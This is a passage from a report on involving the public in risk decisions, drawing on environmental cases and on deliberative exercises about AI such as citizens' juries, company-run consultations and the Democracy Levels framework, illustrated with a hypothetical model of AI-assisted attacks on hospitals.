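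The negotiators represented organised groups, so this example is weak evidence about people with no organisation behind them. The committee also admitted that there was little systematic knowledge about which methods worked, and that the fullest process suited only a few important decisions. For routine ones, it suggested standard procedures that affected people had helped to design. An AI regulator could do the same by holding a long discussion about how to model attacks on hospitals, then applying the resulting rules to each new system.

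### Whether participation improves decisions

In 2008, another Research Council committee reviewed the evidence. Its report, the National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, found that more participatory processes led, on average, to better and more legitimate decisions and left the people involved better able to deal with later ones, but that some processes had made matters worse.

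In the largest study in the review, Thomas Beierle and Jerry Cayford examined 239 cases of environmental decision-making. They rated fewer than a quarter of the processes built on public meetings and hearings as highly successful, compared with over 90% of negotiations and mediations. They cautioned that negotiators sometimes reached agreement by leaving out people or difficult issues. Decisions that scored well on quality also tended to score well on public trust and on resolving conflict, which is evidence against the common worry that officials must accept worse decisions to make them more popular.

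Laura Langbein compared eight rules that the EPA had negotiated with interest groups and six that it had written in the usual way. The 152 participants she questioned rated the negotiated rules higher on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis. But opponents challenged the negotiated rules in court just as often as the others.

Most of this evidence comes from participants' own opinions, and people who have spent months on a process have a reason to believe that it did good work. In a comparison of 30 American estuaries, people in the 20 with a participatory planning programme reported more trust and more effective policies, yet they cooperated less in practice. The committee acknowledged that researchers who like participation may be more likely to study it. The evidence that participation improves legitimacy is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves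 quality, because participants can judge whether a process treated them fairly but not whether it made the water safer.

To make public participation more likely to succeed, an agency should explain at the outset how it will use people's input, provide enough staff and money, and reconsider its conclusions when new information arrives, according to the Academies' press release, *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008). Outside experts whom all sides find credible should review the official analysis. FAS's *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking* quotes the review's statement that the power to define the questions "is critical".

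Meeting time also mattered. At sites where the US government was cleaning up after making nuclear weapons, the most successful advisory boards met for two days every other month. Boards with the same committees that met for three or four hours a month did only slightly better than average. The longer schedule takes twelve days a year, which is a lot to ask of a nurse unless somebody pays for her time.

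### Building a flood model in Pickering

*Participatory modelling* goes further by having people without specialist training help build or revise the model itself. The best-known example is from Pickering, a small town in North Yorkshire that had flooded repeatedly. The government had proposed conventional engineered defences, but the plan had stalled. *Doing flood risk science differently* (Lane, Odoni and colleagues, 2011) describes how scientists and residents studied the problem together.

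Eight residents joined five researchers and a facilitator to form the Ryedale Flood Research Group, according to PreventionWeb's *Bridging the gap between flood science and communities*. The researchers had advertised in shop windows, the library and the supermarket, and on notice boards. The group met regularly for about a year. The scientists began by discussing how floods had behaved in the town and what the existing models assumed, rather than asking residents to comment on a finished model. The residents wanted to explore ways of storing water upstream, so a modeller wrote a new program to test where low earth banks (*bunds*) could hold the water back. The group then presented its results to the town.

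Landström, Whatmore and colleagues (2011) explain in *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* that the group's ideas reached people outside it through the new program. Officials who might have ignored eight residents' hunch about bunds now had a calculation to examine. Forest Research, a government agency, cited the group's proposal in a factsheet on the flood scheme, which the government later funded from 2011 to 2015. Durham University published a statement in which someone involved in the scheme said that the group's model and choice of bund sites had saved the scheme a significant amount of money.

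The finished scheme included one large bund that could hold 120,000 cubic metres of water, along with smaller measures such as log dams. Forest Research reports that modelling predicted a fall in the town's yearly chance of flooding from 25% to 4% or less. If those chances stayed constant, the chance of at least one flood in ten years would fall from 94% to about 34%.

Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering* estimates that the scheme cut the peak of the Boxing Day 2015 flood by 15–20% and kept water out of a museum and a few homes. Lotherington (2016) reports the ecologist Jeremy Biggs's view that the scheme had limited value and remained untested, because the rain around Pickering had not been much above average. Both accounts may be right, since a modest flood can show that a bund works without showing that it would hold back a severe one.

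The residents clearly influenced what the scientists studied, and their proposal reached the government. It is harder to know how much they changed the outcome, because the government might have paid for a similar scheme without them. The group was also only eight people who had answered an advertisement, so it couldn't represent the whole town.

Lane and colleagues were open about their political aim. They wanted to create a public that could intervene in the deadlock as much as they wanted to find a solution. This aim helped the residents, but it could be a problem for a regulator, who needs a model that both sides of a dispute will trust.

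An AI risk model would also be harder to check than a flood model. Jackson and colleagues note that modellers can compare flood estimates with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that most concern them have not happened. The Pickering method should work best for the parts of an AI risk model that describe things people have seen for themselves, such as what happens in a hospital when its computers fail.

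### Ranking risks at an imaginary school

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in which participants only have to compare risks that specialists have already described. Florig, Morgan and colleagues set it out in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (2001), using an imaginary middle school whose pupils face 22 risks, such as school bus crashes, food poisoning and lightning.

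The researchers first define the risks and choose the features that people might care about. These include expected deaths and injuries, how well scientists understand a risk, and how far people can control it. A short summary sheet describes each risk in the same format, so nobody has to read a technical study.

Participants read the sheets and rank the risks alone. They then say how much each feature matters to them, and the researchers calculate the ranking those answers imply. Suppose a mother ranks food poisoning above bus crashes but says deaths matter far more to her than illness. If only the crashes are likely to kill anyone, her answers conflict. She might change either answer, or realise that she cares about something the sheet leaves out. Participants then discuss the risks in a group, agree on a joint ranking, and privately rank the risks again.

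In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (2001), Morgan, DeKay and colleagues tested the method on 218 people. The rankings that participants chose directly were reasonably consistent with those calculated from the weights they gave to the risks' features. Different groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which features mattered most. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks. Participants were generally satisfied with the process and its results.

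However, all 218 participants were professional risk managers, and the test had no lay group. In *Ecological Risk Ranking* (2004), Willis, DeKay and colleagues extended the method to ecological risks and tried it with lay people, with encouraging results. A fair comparison with experts would give both groups the same sheets. Slovic's study found a gap between lay and expert views of nuclear power, but its participants relied on what they already knew, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if both groups had read the same sheets.

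The method also gives a good deal of power to whoever writes the sheets. A writer can look up the number of deaths from school bus crashes, but SaferAI's human and simulated experts disagreed by more than a factor of ten about the total increase in risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. A sheet that gave only a middle estimate would hide that disagreement from the people ranking the risks.

### Five places to open an AI model

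Suppose a regulator is examining a model of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. It could bring the nurses' union in at five points.

| Decision | What people could discuss in public | What might stay restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Whether to include delayed operations and stolen records as well as deaths | Very little |
| How to measure harm | Whether to use deaths, dollars or days of lost care | Very little |
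| Which assumptions to test | How long hospitals take to recover and how staff cope | Attackers' chances at each step, and weaknesses of named hospitals |
| What limit to set | The probability and severity of harm to accept | Test tasks that show how to carry out an attack |
| Who reviews the result | Who appoints the reviewers and which questions they must answer | Dangerous evidence that the reviewers inspect |

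The union could use summary sheets to compare hospital attacks with other harms, including ones the company left out, but somebody still has to decide which harms get a sheet.

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked people with no professional link to AI to read short stories about harm from AI in the news media and suggest who should do what about it. After removing duplicates and unsuitable ideas, the researchers had 228 proposals, which a second group of lay people rated.

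Barnett and colleagues had picked the ten harms partly from people's earlier ratings of how severe and plausible each one was. But one of the researchers, a policy expert, then replaced three of the top ten, including changes to people's jobs, with harms that seemed easier to tackle through policy. The researchers disclosed this, but participants might have thought of a policy for one of the discarded harms if given the chance.

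People without specialist training can help decide how a risk model measures harm. Suppose one kind of cyberattack steals patient records and costs hospitals $20 million a year, while another shuts down their computers, costing $8 million and delaying 4,000 operations a year. The thefts cost more money, but the shutdowns are worse if each delayed operation counts as more than $3,000 of harm. Nurses and patients are well placed to discuss that figure, and they can do so in public without helping criminals.

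Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted modellers to record every assumption, with the evidence for it and how confident they were. An entry in a public version might read "hospitals recover in two days; survey of 12 hospitals; low confidence", which would let nurses see at once which assumption to challenge.

Nurses reviewing a model of a ransomware attack on a hospital can't check every line, so the modellers should first vary each assumption to see which ones change the result. If doubling the recovery time doubles the harm to patients, that assumption is worth an evening of the nurses' time, but they can skip the average ransom if doubling it hardly changes the result. The modellers could test assumptions about attackers with a smaller group that has permission to see the details.

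How much of a risk model can be public also depends on the threat. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue already publishes the general steps of a cyberattack, so a diagram that uses them reveals little that isn't already public. Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent catalogue exists for chemical or biological weapons. A diagram of how to make a pathogen could be dangerous even with every number removed.

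**What limit to set.** A stricter limit may delay a useful product or require expensive safeguards, so people need to weigh protection against its cost. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, offer one way to make such a choice visible. They score combinations of policies with a simple formula:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

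The weights α, β and γ are debatable, and changing them changes which policies rank highest. For example, lay people's support scores were 18.04 for teaching digital literacy in schools and 14.66 for giving users more control over their newsfeeds. Experts scored the costs of these policies at 3 and 1.75 respectively. If we ignore harm reduction, the schools policy ranks higher unless a point of cost is weighted more than 2.7 times as heavily as a point of support (3.38 ÷ 1.25).

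The method has clear weaknesses as a guide to policy. The researchers rated the costs themselves, with only moderate agreement. They estimated how much each policy would reduce harm using a language model trained to match lay people's ratings. Barnett and colleagues stress that these estimates measure perceived harm and that the results should start a discussion rather than end it. But a regulator that published its weights would at least let the union see how much it valued protection relative to cost.

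Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge or extend it with independent information. The union could nominate one evaluator to pursue its questions, but it would have to trust that person's answers. The 2008 review's advice to use experts whom all sides find credible therefore matters more when the evidence is secret.

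The 1996 committee described a procedure by Ortwin Renn and colleagues in which organised interest groups take the first step, specialists the second and citizens chosen by lot the last. For the hospital model, unions, patients' groups and companies could propose the harms and measures, specialists could estimate the effects, and citizens could recommend a limit. The committee warned that it could not recommend the procedure with confidence because too few people had tried it.

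### Paying for the objectors' experts

The 1996 committee recognised that some people would need travel money or expert help to take part meaningfully. It advised agencies to arrange technical assistance from sources those people trust. The British government refused to fund the objectors at Sizewell, but Canada had already tried funding objectors in the 1970s.

The judge Thomas Berger led a public inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley in northern Canada. On his recommendation, the government gave nearly C$1.8 million to Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others who would otherwise have struggled to take part. Applicants had to show that they represented a distinct interest, lacked the money to represent it properly and had a clear plan for spending the funds. The funding let them study the pipeline companies' evidence and call their own experts.

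In *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland* (1977), Berger recommended never building a pipeline across the northern Yukon, and delaying one in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years while the government settled Indigenous land claims. The companies didn't get their pipeline. The funding doesn't fully explain this, because Berger also held hearings in 35 communities and heard from about 1,000 northerners. But the objectors could answer the companies' specialists with their own, which few of the groups involved in the EPA's air pollution rules could do.

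The United States has a more modest scheme for communities near the most polluted waste sites. Under the EPA's Technical Assistance Grants, a local group can initially get up to $50,000 to hire an independent adviser to explain and comment on the official studies. The group normally must contribute 20% of the project's cost, though volunteers' time can count towards this. It can't use the money to collect new data or to sue.

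A grant like that would pay for most of the 60 days that the nurses' analyst might need to understand a large risk assessment. It wouldn't pay for a trial of how much an AI system helps attackers, even the small one that paid its participants $24,000 in total. The union could therefore criticise the company's figure but not produce its own.

From the late 1980s until 1996, an Ontario law let hearing boards order a developer to pay for objectors' lawyers and experts in advance. Objectors used the money to challenge the state electricity company's plan for new nuclear reactors, including its demand forecasts. The company withdrew the plan in 1993. A recession had made the forecasts look too high anyway, so it's hard to say how much the objectors contributed to the withdrawal.

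For AI, making the company pay, as in Ontario, makes more sense than asking a charity to raise the money, because the company creates the need for the review and can afford it. But the company shouldn't choose who gets the money, because it would probably fund its mildest critics. A regulator could collect a fee from every large developer and let an independent body award the grants.

### Can wide participation keep up with AI?

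Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected a trade-off between broad participation and operational effectiveness. A small specialist body could act faster and more decisively, but it might struggle to win trust or get the information it needs. They didn't think one arrangement would suit every decision.

The 2008 review found that improving legitimacy need not make decisions worse, but it didn't show that participation is quick. The Pickering group worked for about a year, while Anthropic published at least five system cards between February and September 2026. If every new system had to wait for a group like Pickering's, the company would either stop releasing systems or, more likely, persuade the government to abolish the group.

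Much of a risk model, however, doesn't change with each release. People's views on whether delayed operations count as harm should last longer than an estimate of what the newest system can do. A regulator could settle the harms, the measures and the limit through a slower public process, and let specialists update the estimates. Workshop participants generally wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, to trigger updates to a model. The same evidence could reopen the public discussion. Emergencies are an exception, because an attack that is under way should be stopped before anyone convenes a citizens' group.

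Organised groups may also use an open process to get their way. The 1996 committee warned that people who benefit from delay might demand more analysis and discussion to justify it. An AI company facing a strict limit could ask for repeated rounds of consultation, as could a campaign group that opposed every release.

Workshop participants pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. Keeping the public out doesn't solve this problem, because those governments had experts and diplomats and would have had influence in a smaller body too. Fixed deadlines and public records of who asked for each change would probably help more than including fewer people.

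Choosing citizens at random makes it harder for a lobby to fill a panel with its supporters, but it may also leave out those who know most or have most to lose. A random group of 30 people might not include a single nurse, so it is worth hearing from affected groups separately, as Renn's procedure does.

### Taking part without having influence

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban renewal programmes, ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result. On the bottom two, officials use meetings to manipulate people or to treat their objections as a problem to be cured. On the middle three, which Arnstein called tokenism, officials inform people, consult them or give them a few seats on a committee, but can still ignore them. Only the top three give citizens real power, through partnership, delegated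 authority or full control.

By her standard, much of what this section describes is tokenism. The EPA could have rejected the drinking water negotiators' advice, and policymakers don't have to read the fact sheets that Barnett and colleagues produced. A clearer warning comes from California, where citizens persuaded officials ranking the state's environmental risks in the 1990s to look harder at which communities bore them. This started a wider debate, and the governor distanced himself from the findings.

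Consulting the public can benefit the people who run the consultation even if it changes nothing. In an experiment that the 2008 review describes, Joseph Arvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator on a space mission. All of them got the same information about its risks and benefits. Those who were also told that the public had helped plan the mission supported the decision significantly more, though they had not taken part in the planning themselves. An AI company could gain support in the same way by announcing a consultation, even if the consultation didn't change the numbers in its risk model.

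Mona Sloane and colleagues call this *participation-washing* in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They also object to companies that use people's unpaid work to improve AI systems and present it as participation. If the nurses correct the hospital model without pay, the company gets a better model and can cite their participation in its next system card to reassure readers, while the nurses may get no say over the release. The 2008 review likewise found that some agencies had used participation to divert people from criticism into safer activities, and that superficial exercises increased distrust of government.

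The public need not have a veto at every stage. If hospital records showed that the nurses' figure of three weeks was unusual, the modellers would be right to choose a lower one. But the regulator could require the company to publish the assumption before and after the discussion, with its reason for keeping or changing it, so that readers could see whether the outsiders had any effect. When the Florida Power Corporation was choosing a site for a power plant, for example, its staff saw how a group of community leaders had weighted the criteria and moved their own weights closer to the group's.

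The union should also be free to help with the risk model and still oppose the release. If the company can advertise the nurses' involvement but the nurses can't publish their objections, they might do better not to take part.

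## What public deliberations about AI have shown

Since 2019, regulators, researchers and AI companies have asked members of the public how AI systems should behave and where people should use them. The results address two doubts about involving people like the nurses: whether people without technical training can handle the technical material, and whether their conclusions affect decisions.

In a *citizens' jury*, a small group that resembles the wider population hears expert witnesses for several days, discusses the evidence and votes. In a *deliberative poll*, a larger group answers the same questionnaire before and after reading briefing materials, talking in small groups and questioning experts. Companies also describe surveys and online votes as public input, but people usually complete these alone, and they don't involve deliberation.

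### Two British juries

In February 2019, citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the systems less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that 451 people applied, mostly through a job website. The organisers chose 18 for each city to match England's population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also matched the jurors' views on automated decisions to a national survey, and turned away anyone with substantial knowledge of the subject. Each juror received £500 for five days, plus £25 for expenses.

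The jurors compared three AI systems in four situations, two medical and two not. The first system was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions. The second matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third beat the expert but gave none. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use | Less accurate, full explanation | As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | More accurate, no explanation |
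|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors favoured accuracy in medicine because a wrong diagnosis could kill someone, and some noted that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. For job applications, they doubted that there was a single best candidate, and they thought an explanation could help rejected applicants do better next time.

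The jurors also noticed a technical problem with the kidney data, which statisticians call selection bias. Only patients who are well enough receive a transplant, so there is little data on how sicker patients would have done with one, and a system trained on this data might underestimate their chances. The jurors may have learned the idea from a witness, but they were still able to apply it.

The votes suggest that people without training can understand a technical trade-off and reach different conclusions about it in different situations. But the study reports only one vote per situation, taken after the discussion, so it doesn't show how much the discussion changed jurors' minds. The result can also depend on who is on the jury. On job applications, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jury split evenly among all three.

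The organisers may have influenced the results too. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, but the witnesses on job applications worked for recruitment agencies. A rejected applicant might have made a stronger case for explanations. The organisers also picked accuracy levels that offered a clear choice between accuracy and explanations, rather than levels that real systems had reached. A simple system that people can understand is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, but a jury that accepts the trade-off as a fact has no reason to ask for such a system.

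The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, helped to pay for the juries. It then worked with the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions, using the juries' findings. They advised organisations to consider the context, as the jurors' votes suggested they should. The jurors' influence on this advice is hard to judge, because in an interim report on the project, ICO (2019) also thanked industry representatives for their contributions.

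### Online votes in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology, worked with OpenAI in 2023 on what it called an *alignment assembly*. About 1,000 Americans repeatedly chose between two short statements at a time about what would make AI safe, and could add statements of their own. The results rank people's concerns but don't show how much danger they would accept. Someone who puts job losses above biological weapons may think an attack is unlikely, or may care more about jobs, and the ranking doesn't show which.

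Later that year, the group and Anthropic ran Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 American adults helped write principles for a chatbot. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements but can't reply to them. Anthropic's researchers then wrote the final version by merging duplicates and rewording some statements, though Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the project as gathering people to draft a constitution.

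Anthropic trained a research model on the result. Deep Ganguli, who worked on the project, told a workshop that the public's principles seemed to make the model less biased, and acknowledged that it would be valuable for outsiders to check this (summarised in National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the principles, which encouraged respect for disability rights, to train a model that it released. This was a real change to a product, although Anthropic decided which principle to take and could have taken none.

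### OpenAI's collective alignment project

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported on pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives, but it had changed some of the *Model Spec* because of them.

A larger project followed in August. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes recruiting about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and explained the rankings. They didn't read the Model Spec or talk to one another, so this was a survey rather than a deliberation, and it couldn't show whether discussion would have changed their views.

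To compare people's rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% would be weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. OpenAI also acknowledges that it had trained the model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

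Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change on political content for broad audiences but declined or deferred proposals on erotica and on political content tailored to particular people.

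OpenAI had a reasonable argument for caution. Participants had judged one conversation at a time, so they hadn't considered whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate millions of voters. But the company could have explained this concern to them and asked again. It says it didn't check its final proposals with the participants.

In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published the reasons behind the rankings as a dataset in *CoVal*. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria for each request.

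One request came from a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants on average wanted the chatbot to state a clear moral objection, but also to keep a neutral tone and not scold. These wishes are in tension, and the short version omits both. Under that version, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging men-only advertising. A jury could have discussed whether someone can object to discrimination without scolding, but survey participants never saw the criteria that others had written.

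To test the dataset, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new answers. Given two answers, a person preferred the one that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the group's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so the criteria reflect the group's preferences better than an individual's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants, and stress that the criteria represent the participants' opinions rather than OpenAI's. Publishing the criteria lets outsiders see what participants asked for, but doesn't commit OpenAI to acting on them.

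### Deliberative polls on chatbots, agents and laws

Meta had already tried a method with real discussion in its 2023 forum on generative AI, which it ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The forum had 1,545 participants, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. Democracy Technologies reports that they attended two online sessions on the principles that should guide how chatbots give advice and interact with people. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues published the results in April 2024 in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. A recurring theme in this forum and a later one, according to Tech Policy Press, was that people were open to many uses of chatbots as long as users were properly informed.

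In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum on *AI agents*, systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip or buying something. The lab's *People Shaping AI* calls it the first forum to involve companies from across the industry, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere taking part. The sample had 503 people from India and the United States, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). The guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them.

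These questions are useful for a company designing a product. But they assume there will be a product, so a participant who thought nobody should let an agent handle money yet would have had to raise that objection herself. They also don't cover people who never use an agent but suffer when someone else's agent makes a mistake.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* describes a related online consultation about how far people trust agents. It also gives a good reason to hurry: companies are already deploying agents, and so are making these decisions whether or not anyone asks the public.

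A month before the agents forum, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on AI regulation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers software that makes predictions and decisions about people, rather than chatbots. The lab compared the results with control groups, which helps separate the effect of the discussions from the effect of any news during the poll. The Colorado group was small, however. Even with a perfectly random sample of that size, a result of 50% could have been about 14 percentage points too high or too low.

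Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a March 2024 deliberative poll in which the lab and Taiwan's digital ministry asked about 450 people how AI could help make online information more trustworthy. That July, Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law that gave online advertising platforms new duties, including disclosing deepfakes. The government was already worried about scam advertisements before the poll, so the law might have passed anyway. But a ministry that asks the public about a bill it is preparing can use the answers in that bill, while many of the other exercises had no obvious use for theirs.

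### Behaviour, law and acceptable risk

The exercises cover quite different decisions, and most say little about catastrophic risk.

| Exercise | Participants | How they took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries, 2019 | 36 | Five days of evidence and discussion | When AI decisions need an explanation |
| Alignment assembly, 2023 | About 1,000 | Online voting | Which risks matter most |
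| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | Online voting | How a chatbot should behave |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 | Online discussion | How chatbots should behave |
| Taiwan's poll, 2024 | About 450 | Online discussion | Trustworthy information online |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 | Individual survey | How a chatbot should behave |
| National poll on AI policies, 2025 | 254 | Discussion | A law on automated decisions |
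| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | 503 | Discussion | How people should use agents |

Only the 2023 alignment assembly dealt mainly with risk, and it asked people to rank risks rather than set a limit. None of these exercises asked participants whether a company should release a particular model, or what probability of a disaster they would accept in return for the model's benefits.

None of these deliberations appears to have given participants a quantitative risk model either. The British jurors came closest, because they compared systems with different stated accuracy. But they received each level as a fact and didn't have to examine how it was estimated. They never faced the nurses' problem with the hospital model, whose answer depends on an assumption about recovery time that might be wrong.

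A jury on acceptable risk could use much the same format. Suppose a company could release its system now, which would add one attack on a hospital a year, or spend six months on safeguards that would cut this to one every five years. Jurors could hear from a nurse, a security specialist and a patient who would benefit from an early release. They could then vote on the choice, and vote again assuming that the system would add three attacks a year instead of one. If most changed their votes, the company would know that its decision depended on an uncertain estimate.

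Ovadya and colleagues think such decisions may be good candidates for public control. They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision burdens other people, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. One of their examples is deciding which safety thresholds a company must meet before it releases an increasingly capable model. By this standard, the companies have mostly consulted the public on the wrong questions. Patients can't opt out of a cyberattack on their hospital, whereas users who dislike a chatbot's tone can often change the settings or switch to a competitor's chatbot.

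### How much power the organisers gave away

Ovadya and colleagues use their *Democracy Levels*, which they modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, to compare exercises. At Level 0, the company or government decides alone. At Level 1, it uses a democratic process to inform its decision, but chooses when to ask, what to ask and how to interpret the answer.

The public has more power at each higher level. At Level 2, participants write a complete rule, which takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under a procedure or criteria it set beforehand. At Level 3, the company can't veto a result that is feasible and within the agreed subject. At Level 4, the company also promises to start a binding process whenever a certain condition is met, such as the planned release of a new model. At Level 5, democratic bodies decide when and how to hold these processes.

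Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at Level 1, and say that Collective Constitutional AI arguably moved Anthropic from Level 0 to Level 1. By the same definitions, the British juries and OpenAI's project also belong at Level 1. The ICO, Anthropic and OpenAI all made changes afterwards, but each organisation decided for itself what to change.

The levels measure how much power the public receives, so they don't show whether an exercise was fair or well informed. Meta's Oversight Board, a body of outside experts, makes binding decisions about individual posts on the company's platforms. Ovadya and colleagues put the board at Level 4, but point out that Meta didn't design it to represent the public. The board still shows that a large technology company can bind itself to decisions made by outsiders.

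A higher level isn't always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding decision can commit everyone to a mistake if the participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. The framework comes from people with a stake in the subject. Several work for organisations that promote or run public deliberations, and two worked at Meta. But its definitions are clear enough for anyone to apply.

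Level 2 would be a modest change for a company that already consults people. Suppose a jury recommended that no new system should add more than one hospital attack every two years on average. The company could no longer quietly ignore that recommendation. It would still make the final decision, but it would have to either adopt the limit or veto it for a reason it had listed in advance, such as clear evidence that the jury had relied on a false figure.

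### Too complex, or too busy?

The most common objection to public deliberations about AI is that the subject is too complex for people without training. Ovadya and colleagues agree that untrained people shouldn't make technical decisions, just as they shouldn't diagnose patients. But they argue that many decisions about AI depend heavily on values, and that citizens' assemblies have handled similarly complex problems with help from experts.

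The British juries partly support this reply. Jurors gave relevant reasons, distinguished between medicine and recruitment, and understood that a system could learn from biased data. They had five days and plenty of help, though, and the organisers had reduced each problem to three options. This is good evidence that people can weigh values once somebody has explained the facts, but not that they could find a mistake in those facts, which the nurses would have to do to challenge a risk model.

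A jury's organisers could test whether jurors notice false assumptions, as SaferAI's researchers did when they gave a reviewer falsified probabilities. The organisers could plant a few false assumptions in a practice model, count how many the jurors questioned, and reveal them all before the jurors moved on to the real model. If jurors caught the errors about hospitals but missed the ones about malware, the organisers would know that the jurors needed an expert's help with malware.

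Ovadya and colleagues accept that many people won't have the time or interest to take part, but point out that not everyone has to be involved all the time. Organisers have found enough people when they recruited actively. The British juries had more than 12 applicants for every place, and 685 of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 participants came back for the test of the dataset. The OECD's open online consultation on AI risk thresholds, by contrast, attracted only 45 people.

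However, the number of applicants doesn't show who is missing. An offer of £500 on a job website attracts people who are looking for work and can spare five days. Of the British jurors, 61% were employed, compared with 76% of the working-age population. Part of this gap is probably due to retired jurors, since the national figure leaves out retired people. Still, a nurse who couldn't get a week off would have found it hard to take part, even if she cared a lot about AI in hospitals.

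### Who chooses the people, the facts and the question

Selecting participants involves political choices even if an algorithm does it. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning et al., 2026) cites a criticism of the Global Assembly, an international citizens' assembly on climate change. The assembly's selection algorithm left out Pacific island states in the name of fairness, although climate change threatens them more than almost anywhere else. An algorithm that gives everyone the same chance of selection will usually pick few people from small populations, so somebody has to decide whether groups more exposed to a risk should get extra places.

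OpenAI's requirement that participants read English left out most people in many of the countries where it has users. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* criticises exercises by AI companies for using narrow samples, meeting only online and screening out people who know little about AI. This screening may make the answers better informed, but it removes the people whose ability to learn the subject is in doubt. The British organisers instead turned away people with expertise.

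The briefing materials can also push participants towards an answer. A company that wanted support for an early release could tell jurors about patients who would benefit and describe the added risk as "one more attack a year", without mentioning how long hospitals take to recover. The British juries had some protection against this, because three overseers with no stake in the result checked the materials for bias and the researchers who analysed the discussions hadn't helped to design them. But these checks didn't remove the imbalance between the medical witnesses and the others, so on a more controversial question each side might need to choose some of the witnesses.

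Companies paid for or helped to organise many of the exercises. The Behavioural Insights Team found that Meta's forums were feasible and produced informed discussions and concrete recommendations, but it designed and ran forums for Meta, so its findings need independent confirmation. DeepMind was a partner in a citizens' jury on AI decisions that RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* describes. Sponsorship can influence which questions participants get to answer, though it doesn't make their views less sincere.

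Claudia Chwalisz, who leads DemocracyNext, asked in a speech whether an exercise commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever provide real democratic oversight, or whether it is a sophisticated way for that organisation to seek legitimacy. She still thought the companies' experiments were useful building blocks. The answer probably depends on what the company puts on the agenda. OpenAI let participants disagree with its rules on political content and published their criteria, including ones that conflict with its policies. But neither OpenAI's project nor the agents forum asked people whether a company should delay a release.

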